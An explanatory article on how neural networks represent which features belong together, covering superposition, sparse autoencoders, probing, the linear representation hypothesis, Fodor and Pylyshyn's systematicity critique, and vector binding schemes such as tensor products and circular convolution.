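# Relational composition and variable binding in neural network representations

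## What does it mean to describe a network's state as a list of active features?

Relational composition is how a neural network encodes the way the parts of an input fit together, such as which adjective goes with which noun or who did what to whom. Its elementary step is binding, or representing that particular items belong together. In the sentence "The dog bit the man", for example, binding links the dog to the role of biter. Interpretability research tries to determine what the numbers inside a trained network stand for, and much of it treats the network's state at any moment as a list of features, each present to some degree.

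### From a sentence to vectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The dog bit the man" becomes five tokens, one per word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and then carries one list per token position through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The list at one layer and one position is called an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

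Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose internals are usually described as in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. A layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative.

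The layers alternate between multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention. An MLP passes the vector at each position through a bank of simple units, called neurons, without using any other position. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads. A head transforms the vector at every position with one matrix, takes a weighted average of the results, and transforms that average with a second matrix before adding it to the stream at the receiving position. The weights depend on how well the receiving position's vector matches each of the others.

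At the start, the vector at "bit" contains no information about dogs. If an attention head gives "dog" a large weight when it computes its output for "bit", the vector at "bit" then contains some information about the dog too. In GPT-style models, information flows only from left to right, so the vector at "man" can draw on the whole sentence, but the vector at "dog" can never reflect that a man appears later.

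### The feature list as a formula

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the feature-list account of an activation vector as a weighted sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here x is the activation vector, with n entries. Each vᵢ is a unit vector whose direction represents feature i. The coefficient aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and m is the number of features the network can represent at that point. Most coefficients are zero on any given input. At the token "dog", the active features might be "animal", "singular noun" and "pet", while thousands of others, such as those for legal jargon or Python syntax, have coefficients of zero. Wattenberg and Viégas call this the "bag of features" model because it records which features are active and how strongly, but no structure among them.

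The idea that directions carry meaning became popular through word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Such analogies never worked consistently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on them in one test and below 30% in a larger one.

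Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They choose the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. In practice, researchers call a property of the input a feature when they think the network represents it by a direction. The computation that determines whether "animal" applies may be very nonlinear, since only the step from the coefficients to x has to be linear.

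### More features than dimensions

To read a coefficient back, one takes the inner product of x with the feature's direction: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. For two vectors of length 1 the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Applied to the sum above, it gives

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩).

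If all the directions are perpendicular, the second part of the reading is zero, so the reading is exact. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Storing more features than dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions is called superposition. The second part of the reading is then small rather than zero, and is called interference.

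Suppose five feature directions lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and each feature is read by taking the dot product of its direction with the state x. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so features 2 and 5 seem faintly present though they are absent. Neurons can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. But when features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The strongest reading is now for feature 2, which is absent. No method of reading x could correct this, because x is exactly the vector that feature 2 alone would produce at strength 0.62.

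So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, and it works much better with more dimensions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude. Ten active features of strength 1 then produce a stray reading of around 0.1 on an absent feature, which is easy to filter out. The number of directions that can be perpendicular to each other, to within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

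A small network also learned the pentagon arrangement on its own. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them, with a final step that set negative values to zero. When all the features were usually active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition never appeared without the nonlinear final step. The experiment demonstrates superposition in very simple networks, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how far the result applies to real ones.

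The number of dimensions needed to store features in superposition depends on how the features are read out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are active at a time and a linear readout must recover each of them, on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice and nearly that many are necessary. That many dimensions suffice because they can hold m directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below ε/k, so k active features can disturb any reading by at most ε. With an arbitrary nonlinear decoder, a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, rather than k², would be enough.

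### How researchers look for features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the directions without anyone specifying them. It is a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero, which yields a long list of coefficients. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its own learned direction and adds the results to rebuild x. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. The result is a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of the active ones.

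Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. They closely studied one with 4,096 directions, many of which had a recognisable meaning. They left open whether the model is built out of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The description also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with their reconstruction by an SAE with 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

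With a probe, the researcher instead starts from a property, such as who did the biting. The researcher collects many sentences in which a dog bites a man or a man bites a dog, records the activation vector at the last token of each, labels each vector with the biter, and trains a small model, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the vector. Good accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is in the vector. Poor accuracy is harder to interpret, since the researcher may have picked the wrong property. Lee and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% at predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

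Even a perfect probe cannot show that the network uses the information, because a vector can contain by-products that no later layer uses. Activation patching tests for use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and it also applies to sentences about who bit whom. Suppose the original prompt is "The dog bit the man. The one who did the biting was the", and a second prompt swaps "dog" and "man" in the first sentence. An experimenter runs the model on the second prompt and saves the activation vector at some layer and position, then runs the model on the original prompt and overwrites the vector at the same place with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "dog" to "man", that vector carries information that the model uses to answer.

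The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that gives the wrong answer shows whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction shows whether it is necessary. When the answer depends on two components jointly, restoring just one has no effect, though damaging either does. When two components back each other up, damaging one may change little, so a null result does not prove that the model isn't using the information there. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. In the biting example, both runs contain the concept of a bite, so patching would not reveal how the model represents biting itself.

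### Three claims under one name

Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that activations encode information as a weighted sum of feature directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how to formulate the hypothesis. The name is used for at least three claims, and researchers often count evidence for one as evidence for the others.

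Linear readability is the weakest of these claims. A property is linearly readable if a fixed weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant, approximates the property's value across a range of inputs. Linear probes test this for one property at a time, so a successful probe doesn't show how the vector encodes anything else.

Additivity means that the whole vector x is a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. SAEs assume this. Additivity does not guarantee linear readability. The pentagon with two active features is a counterexample, and Garg and colleagues established the general result. Even when a feature can be read linearly, its own direction may not be the best one to read it with. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The inner product with (1, −0.75) still recovers the strength of "cat"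 exactly, because that reading vector is perpendicular to "happy". A probe can therefore find a direction quite different from the one the network uses to store the feature.

The most ambitious claim is that each direction is a self-contained concept, one that a person could understand without knowing which other features are active. Elhage and colleagues call this property decomposability and consider it the most important one because it would let researchers study a network piece by piece. Additivity does not guarantee it. Several language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two directions. If Monday is the starting point, a coefficient of 0.62 on the first direction fits both Tuesday and Sunday, and the second coefficient is needed to tell them apart. The vector is still a sum, but neither direction means much on its own. The example is disputed, because *From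 Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that such circles can also arise when a network compresses ordinary one-directional features that tend to occur together. The circle alone therefore does not show whether the underlying features are self-contained.

Each claim can also be about some features or about all of them. The claim about all features looks false, at least for some networks. Small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, can store token positions in concentric layers instead of along directions. The claim about some features has plenty of support, but, as Lee and colleagues complain, it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim specify the model, layer, property and dataset, and whether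 the claim is about information that is present or information that the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings, which is as much as the evidence supports.

A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" fits both "The man bit the dog" and "The dog bit the man", yet language models can distinguish the two sentences. How do trained networks represent which items belong together, and in which roles? Can methods that describe activations as lists of features detect this structure?

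## Why can a sum of active features not say who did what to whom?

Addition gives the same result in any order. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the problem with a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. If a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, both scenes get the same vector. Adding a third vector for "sitting on" doesn't help, because both scenes contain that too.

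The argument needs four premises:

1. The activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions.
2. Features carry no role. "Duck" has the same direction and the same strength whether the duck is on top or underneath.
3. One vector holds the whole scene.
4. The two scenes contain the same things and properties, and differ only in how these fit together.

The two sums are therefore equal. No probe or later layer that receives only this vector can distinguish the scenes, however powerful it is. Interference between features in superposition shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, but the two sums would still be equal even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction.

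The argument must assume that neither a feature's direction nor its strength depends on its role. A network could give "duck" a strength of 2 when the duck is on top and 1 when it is underneath, and the sums would then differ. But those numbers would no longer measure how strongly "duck" is present, and anyone reading the list of active features would have to know that strength also encodes position.

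### Colours and shapes

*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses the standard example of two images, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. With one feature for each colour and each shape, the sums are as follows.

| | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
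| **First image** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Second image** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

For some pairs of objects, the sum is unambiguous. A red square and a blue square add up to (1, 1, 2, 0), and no other pair of objects gives that sum. The sum is ambiguous when the objects differ in both colour and shape. Three such objects allow six pairings of colours with shapes, and five allow 120.

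*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines conditional binding information, I(O; Z | F), as how much a network's representation Z reveals about the objects in a scene once the features are known. F lists the features present, and O lists the objects, which are combinations of features. Suppose the two images in the table are equally likely. They have the same F and the same sum, so if Z is the sum, it contains 0 bits of binding information, while a representation that distinguished the images would contain 1 bit.

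Some trained models make binding errors. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* cites experiments by Campbell and colleagues in which vision-language models, which take images as well as text, described scenes less accurately as more of the objects shared features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found that when one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, searched for a target object among distractors, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, as one would expect if objects with a common feature have overlapping representations. But Assouel and colleagues found that vision-language models also have a mechanism that binds features by indexing objects by location, and traced binding errors to failures of that mechanism, so such errors do not prove that the representation is a bare sum.

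### Putting the role into the feature

An obvious repair is to replace "dog" with two features, "dog as agent" for a dog that acts and "dog as patient" for a dog that something acts on. "The dog bit the man" then becomes

dog as agent + bite + man as patient,

while "The man bit the dog" becomes

man as agent + bite + dog as patient.

The two sums differ, so role-tagged features are enough for a single event. They fail when one vector has to hold two events of the same kind. "The dog bit the man and the cat bit the mouse" becomes

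dog as agent + cat as agent + man as patient + mouse as patient + 2 × bite.

"The dog bit the mouse and the cat bit the man" produces the same sum. A reader could tell from the sum that the dog and cat did the biting and the man and mouse were bitten, but not who bit whom. The two agents correspond to the colours in the table, and the two patients to the shapes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn made this objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) with the sentence "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". Having two different verbs makes the problem worse, because "Mary as patient" doesn't indicate whether someone loves or hates her. There are therefore four ways to assemble two events from the list, compared with two in the biting example.

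Finer features such as "dog as biter of a man" would separate the two biting sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a network would then need about as many features as a language has sentences. Even these features would not distinguish "The dog bit the man because the cat bit the mouse" from "The cat bit the mouse because the dog bit the man", since both contain the same two bites.

Numbering the events works better. A reader can recover the pairing from "dog as agent of event 1" and "man as patient of event 1", as long as the network has features for enough event numbers. But the entries in the list are then no longer independent, because finding whom the dog bit means looking for the patient with the same event number. The description therefore has a structure that a bag of features lacks.

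### The problem before language models

Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns, already recognised this difficulty. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) listed the field's open problems and described most of them as routine remaining work. He called the two exceptions, separating a figure from its background and recognising relations, the "most baffling impediments" to perceptrons that could think abstractly.

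Von der Malsburg's review *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* repeats one of Rosenblatt's examples. A visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field, and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. A triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half together activate all four neurons, so the output neuron fires by mistake. People make similar mistakes when they see an image too briefly.

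Von der Malsburg called this the "superposition catastrophe". Superposition here means the merging of several objects' features in one state, which can happen even when there are plenty of dimensions. His preferred solution was to separate the objects by timing. Neurons that respond to the same object fire together, and those that respond to another object fire at a different moment, so no single state has to hold the whole scene. But the groups have to fire in turn, which limits how much structure the brain can represent in a fraction of a second.

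### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They claimed that networks could not explain systematicity, the fact that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. For example, every native speaker of English who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well know only one of these sentences, because each can be learned separately.

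Their explanation is that both sentences, and the thoughts they express, consist of the same parts in different arrangements. In a symbol system, the expression "John loves the girl" literally contains the symbol "John", and the system's operations depend on that symbol's position. If "John as agent" and "John as patient" are separate, unanalysed features, nothing explains why a mind that has one should have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that the two would have no more in common than either has with "has a handle". So on their view, role tags are inadequate even for a single event, because they distinguish the two sentences without explaining why people who understand one also understand the other.

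This leads to a dilemma. If a network's representations have no internal structure, the network cannot explain systematicity. If they do have such structure, the network merely implements a symbol system, as a computer's circuits implement a program, and the explanation lies in the symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks of the second kind, but denied that they were a new theory of the mind.

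Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that the critique wrongly assumes connectionists reject structured representations, when many had tried to build them into networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several networks that were said to meet the challenge, but found it generally unclear whether they did. Much of this debate was about what should count as a theory of the mind. Whether a trained network's structure "merely" implements symbols matters less to someone trying to understand the network, because there is structure to find either way.

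*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, whereas most later tests measure behaviour. One test, SCAN, requires a network to translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Bastings and colleagues argued that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN without any structured representation. Likewise, correct answers about who bit whom show that a language model has the information, but not how it represents it.

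Vegner and colleagues recommend Robert Hadley's 1994 scale of systematicity. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations of familiar words only if each word appears in a position it occupied in training. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in new positions. The scale makes Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about role tags testable. A network that learns unrelated features for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" could be weakly systematic, because it could combine "dog as agent" with any patient it had learned. But if it had seen dogs only as agents, it would have no feature for "dog as patient". Strong systematicity would require some connection between the two features.

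### The binding problem in modern networks

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, brought the issue back to machine learning. They defined the binding problem as a network's inability to flexibly combine information from across the network as the situation requires. They divided it into three tasks: splitting raw input into objects, keeping each object's features separate from those of other objects, and using the objects to build larger structures. A code for colour and shape fails at the second task if it represents a red apple and a green pear the same way as a green apple and a red pear.

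In 2020, Greff and colleagues blamed the binding problem for neural networks' poor generalisation. Networks have improved so much since then that those failures are weak evidence about current ones, but the paper's analysis of a trade-off is still useful. A good code has to keep objects apart and still describe them all in the same format. A network can avoid mixing up two objects by learning separate features for each, such as "red, first object" and "red, second object". But if these features have nothing in common, the network cannot easily determine that the two objects are the same colour.

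One way to do both is to give each object its own vector, or slot, and process every slot with the same weights. If the network assigns one slot to each category, it cannot represent two objects of the same category at once. Role tags fail for the same reason when there are two agents.

### What a catalogue of features leaves out

By 2024, sparse autoencoders had produced large catalogues of features, and researchers hoped to use them to understand and control networks. Wattenberg and Viégas argued that this success is incomplete until researchers know how networks combine features into relations. They noted that most computer programs use data structures far more intricate than sets, and that code is hard to read when it treats memory as just a collection of bits. They predicted two kinds of error in the catalogues. A single concept might appear as several apparently unrelated features,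 because the network stores it differently in different roles. Other information, including relations, might not appear at all. They described their arguments as conjectural and based on idealised settings.

Fodor and Pylyshyn questioned what networks can represent, whereas Wattenberg and Viégas suspected that networks do represent relations and questioned whether a person could find them in a list of features.

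A distinction that the network makes can be missing from the list of active features in only a few ways. Suppose the activation vectors for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" differ at some position, but a sparse autoencoder produces the same coefficients for both. Its decoder then outputs the same vector for both, so at least one reconstruction is wrong, and the difference between the sentences is in the reconstruction error. If the coefficients differ but the researcher's descriptions of the active features do not, the descriptions omit the distinction. For example, the dictionary might contain separate directions for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient", both labelled "dog". The researcher may also have looked at the wrong position, such as the token "dog" in "The dog bit the man", which comes before the verb.

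### Which premises can a defender reject?

If a single vector distinguishes two arrangements of the same things, then either it is not a sum of features or some of its features encode roles. The second possibility is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. Fodor and Pylyshyn's unanalysed features were unrelated to each other, but a fixed mathematical operation could turn the direction for "dog as agent" into the direction for "dog as patient". This would preserve the connection that systematicity seems to require.

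There is evidence that a single vector can store bindings. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) studied models that compress a whole input, such as an image with several objects, into one vector. Earlier work had suggested a trade-off between recognising individual concepts, such as "red", and recognising which concepts belong to the same object, but the new study found that one embedding space can support both. With little training data, the models recognised concepts in unfamiliar objects but failed to generalise to the objects themselves. With more data, they did both. The commutativity argument therefore rules out only one way of storing bindings in a vector, as a sum of features that carry no role.

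The argument also assumes that one vector holds everything, which is open to challenge. Greff and colleagues count self-attention models, such as transformers, among those with a slot for each item. A transformer has eleven vectors for "The dog bit the man and the cat bit the mouse", one per word. The vector at "man" could contain "dog as agent" and the vector at "mouse" could contain "cat as agent", so role tags would be enough at each position. The two-event argument would still apply wherever a single position has to hold both bites, as the last position might when the model is about to answer a question about both.

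## How can a single vector store who filled which role?

A vector can record who bit whom if we transform each item's vector according to its role before adding the vectors together. "Dog" as the biter then contributes a different vector from "dog" as the victim, and a fixed rule connects the two. Researchers developed many such rules between about 1990 and 2010, before large language models existed. The rules differ in how many dimensions they need and how much noise they introduce.

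### One matrix per role

The simplest rule multiplies each item by a matrix that belongs to its role. To store the ordered pair (x, y), choose two different n × n matrices, A and B, and compute

r = Ax + By.

Wattenberg and Viégas call this additive matrix binding. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "man" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B move every entry two places to the right, with entries that fall off the end returning at the start. Then

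- (dog, man) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- (man, dog) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

A plain sum would give (1, 1, 0, 0) for both. In general, the two orders differ by (A − B)(x − y), which is zero only if x and y are equal or if A and B have the same effect on x − y.

Four dimensions are enough to keep two items in two roles completely apart. A network that stores features in superposition has no such room, so its readings are approximate. Suppose A and B are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing any lengths or angles. To find out how strongly feature vᵢ is present in x, take the inner product of r with Avᵢ:

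⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ = ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ + ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩.

The term ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ is what x alone would give, because A preserves inner products. The other term is an error, which is usually small because B turns y in a direction unrelated to Avᵢ. Taking the inner product with Bvᵢ instead reads the features of y.

Each additional role adds another error term. The errors vary in sign and partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number. In 1,000 dimensions, a hundred roles with one unit-length item each shift a reading by about 0.3. Binding therefore uses the same limited capacity as superposition. With m possible items and two roles, a network needs 2m nearly perpendicular directions instead of m.

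Wattenberg and Viégas also consider the form r = x + A₁y₁ + … + Aₖyₖ, in which a vector keeps its own content x and each matrix defines a slot where a network could write other content. All the slots occupy the same dimensions. An attention layer does something similar when it adds transformed information from other tokens to a residual stream. But the matrices of attention heads have low rank, so they send many directions to zero, and a feature can be recovered from such a slot only if the matrix roughly preserves the feature's length. Training also isn't guaranteed to keep the slots separate.

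Applied repeatedly, the rule can encode a tree. Fix two random matrices, M₁ for left branches and M₂ for right branches, and compute each parent from its children as M₁(left child) + M₂(right child). If "old dog barked" has the structure ((old, dog), barked), its vector is

M₁M₁ old + M₁M₂ dog + M₂ barked.

The structure (old, (dog, barked)) would instead give

M₁ old + M₂M₁ dog + M₂M₂ barked.

The matrices in front of each word give its path from the top of the tree. The scheme works because the order of matrix multiplication matters. If M₁M₂ equaled M₂M₁, "dog" would contribute the same vector to both trees. The left branch of the first tree can be recovered by multiplying the tree's vector by the transpose of M₁, which undoes M₁ if M₁ is orthogonal. The result is M₁ old + M₂ dog, the vector for "old dog", plus a rotated copy of "barked" that acts as noise. The number of words in a full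 binary tree doubles with each added level, so the noise soon becomes a problem.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed what became the standard scheme, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It represents the role by a vector too. The outer product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a grid of numbers in which row i, column j contains fᵢ × rⱼ. A tensor product representation (TPR) is the sum of these grids over all the filler–role pairs in a structure:

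T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ.

Roles can be grammatical, but they can also be positions in a sequence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) encodes the sequence 2, 1, 7 with the digits as fillers and "first", "second" and "third" as roles.

To encode "dog bites man", let the agent role be r₁ = (1, 0) and the patient role be r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are deliberately not perpendicular. Let "dog" be (5, 10) and "man" be (10, 0). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. The outer products are as follows.

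- dog ⊗ agent has rows (5, 0) and (10, 0).
- man ⊗ patient has rows (6, 8) and (0, 0).
- Their sum, T, has rows (11, 8) and (10, 0).

Recovering a filler, or unbinding, requires a vector whose inner product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other role. For the agent this is u₁ = (1, −0.75), since 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0. For the patient it is u₂ = (0, 1.25). Taking the inner product of each row of T with u₁ gives

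11 × 1 + 8 × (−0.75) = 5 and 10 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 10,

which is (5, 10), or "dog". With u₂, the rows give 8 × 1.25 = 10 and 0, which is "man". The method works because T applied to u₁ equals dog × (r₁ · u₁) + man × (r₂ · u₁), and the two inner products are 1 and 0.

For "man bites dog", man ⊗ agent has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), and dog ⊗ patient has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The sum has rows (13, 4) and (6, 8), so it differs from T. Unbinding with the same u₁ now gives (10, 0), which is "man", and unbinding with u₂ gives (5, 10), which is "dog".

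Exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with N entries therefore allow exact recovery for at most N roles. A simpler method uses the role vector itself for unbinding, but this is exact only if the roles are perpendicular unit vectors. In the example, applying r₁ to T gives (11, 10), which is "dog" plus 0.6 times "man". Smolensky calls the unwanted "man" part an intrusion. For roles of equal length, its weight relative to the correct filler's is the cosine of the angle between the roles.

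This simpler method still works, with errors, when there are more roles than dimensions. Smolensky calculated that for random unit role vectors in N dimensions, the expected intrusion from each other role shrinks as 1/√N. The number of bindings at which the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler therefore grows as √N, and is about 40 for N = 1,000. Smolensky notes that this estimate is very conservative because it adds up the sizes of the errors, even though errors of opposite sign cancel. Each extra binding makes all the readings slightly worse, whereas a computer with a fixed set of registers can store nothing more once they are full.

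Given "dog", a similar unbinding calculation recovers the role that the dog fills. If the dog bit itself, the result is the sum of the agent and patient vectors.

Operations on whole structures can be simple too. Smolensky encoded binary trees by giving each leaf a role that stands for its path from the top. A single linear map then extracts the left half of any tree. It removes the first step from the paths in that half and deletes everything in the other half, whatever the fillers are. This is the kind of position-dependent operation that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols.

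The main disadvantage of a TPR is its size. If filler and role vectors have 1,000 entries each, T has a million. Flattening T into a list and applying a linear map can shorten it. Each filler f then contributes Aᵣf, where the matrix Aᵣ depends only on the role, so the compressed TPR is a case of additive matrix binding. Unlike choosing a separate random matrix for each role, this method gives similar role vectors similar matrices.

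### Keeping the vector short

Schemes for binding and adding vectors are called vector symbolic architectures. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) covers eleven of them. Many can be understood as ways to compress the outer product.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used circular convolution, which binds two vectors of length n into another vector of length n. Each entry of the result is a sum of n entries of the outer product, taken along a diagonal that wraps around at the edges. For vectors c and x of length 3, the convolution c ⊛ x has the entries

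- c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂.

The three sums contain all nine products, but the individual products can't be read from them. Even so, x can be recovered approximately if the vectors' entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/n. Let c\* be c with every entry after the first in reverse order, here (c₀, c₂, c₁). Convolving c with c\* gives a vector whose first entry is the sum of the squares of c's entries, which is close to 1, and whose other entries are small. Convolving x with (1, 0, 0) leaves x unchanged, and c\* ⊛ c is close to that vector, so c\* ⊛ (c ⊛ x) is x plus noise.

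Even with a single pair, the noise is about as long as x, so the recovered vector has a cosine of about 0.7 with x. Plate's solution was a clean-up memory, a separate store of all the valid items, which returns the one closest to the noisy vector. In 500 dimensions, the cosine between unrelated random vectors is typically around 0.04, so 0.7 is easily enough to identify the item.

Plate encodes "Mark ate the fish" as

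s = eat + (eat-agent ⊛ Mark) + (eat-object ⊛ the fish).

Because s is no longer than the vector for "Mark", it can itself be a filler. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" is

cause + (cause-agent ⊛ hunger) + (cause-object ⊛ s).

One way to find the eater is to unbind the object of "cause", clean up the result to get s, and then unbind the agent of "eat" from s. Unbinding both roles at once is faster but noisier, while the step-by-step method works only if the clean-up memory contains s.

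Another drawback of convolution is that the order of the vectors makes no difference. If one act of causing is the agent of a second, and a third is the second's object, then the agent of the object and the object of the agent have the same combined role. Plate gives each verb its own role vectors, which prevents most such confusions but not this one, because all the verbs are the same. Some variants of convolution do depend on order.

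Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, used random vectors of 10,000 bits. Binding compares two vectors bit by bit and records 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation called exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕). XOR also ignores order, and binding a vector to itself gives nothing but zeros. A version that Wattenberg and Viégas describe avoids both problems by first rearranging the bits of one vector with a fixed permutation P:

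r = x ⊕ P(y).

If x = 1100, y = 1010, and P moves each bit one place to the right, with the last bit moving to the front, then P(y) = 0101 and r = x ⊕ P(y) = 1001. Swapping x and y gives a different result, y ⊕ P(x) = 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. With a single pair, either vector can be recovered exactly from r and the other vector. Given y, x is r ⊕ P(y) = 1001 ⊕ 0101 = 1100. Given x, r ⊕ x = 0101, and undoing the permutation gives y = 1010.

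Storing several pairs in one vector adds noise. One way to combine three bound pairs is to set each bit to the value that at least two of them share. The result then matches each pair in about 75% of its bits. XOR preserves the number of bits by which two vectors differ, so unbinding with one item of a pair gives a vector that differs from the other item in about 2,500 of the 10,000 bits. Two unrelated vectors differ in about 5,000 bits, and Kanerva calculated that fewer than one in a billion random vectors lie within 4,700 bits of a given one. A clean-up memory would therefore almost never return the wrong item.

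### How much can one vector hold?

The table compares the schemes for fillers and roles with 1,000 entries each.

| Scheme | Size of the result | Recovery from one binding | Recovery from several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive matrices | 1,000 | Exact | Noisy |
| Tensor product | 1,000,000 | Exact | Exact for up to 1,000 independent roles |
| Circular convolution | 1,000 | Noisy | Noisier |
| XOR with permutation | 1,000 bits | Exact | Noisy |

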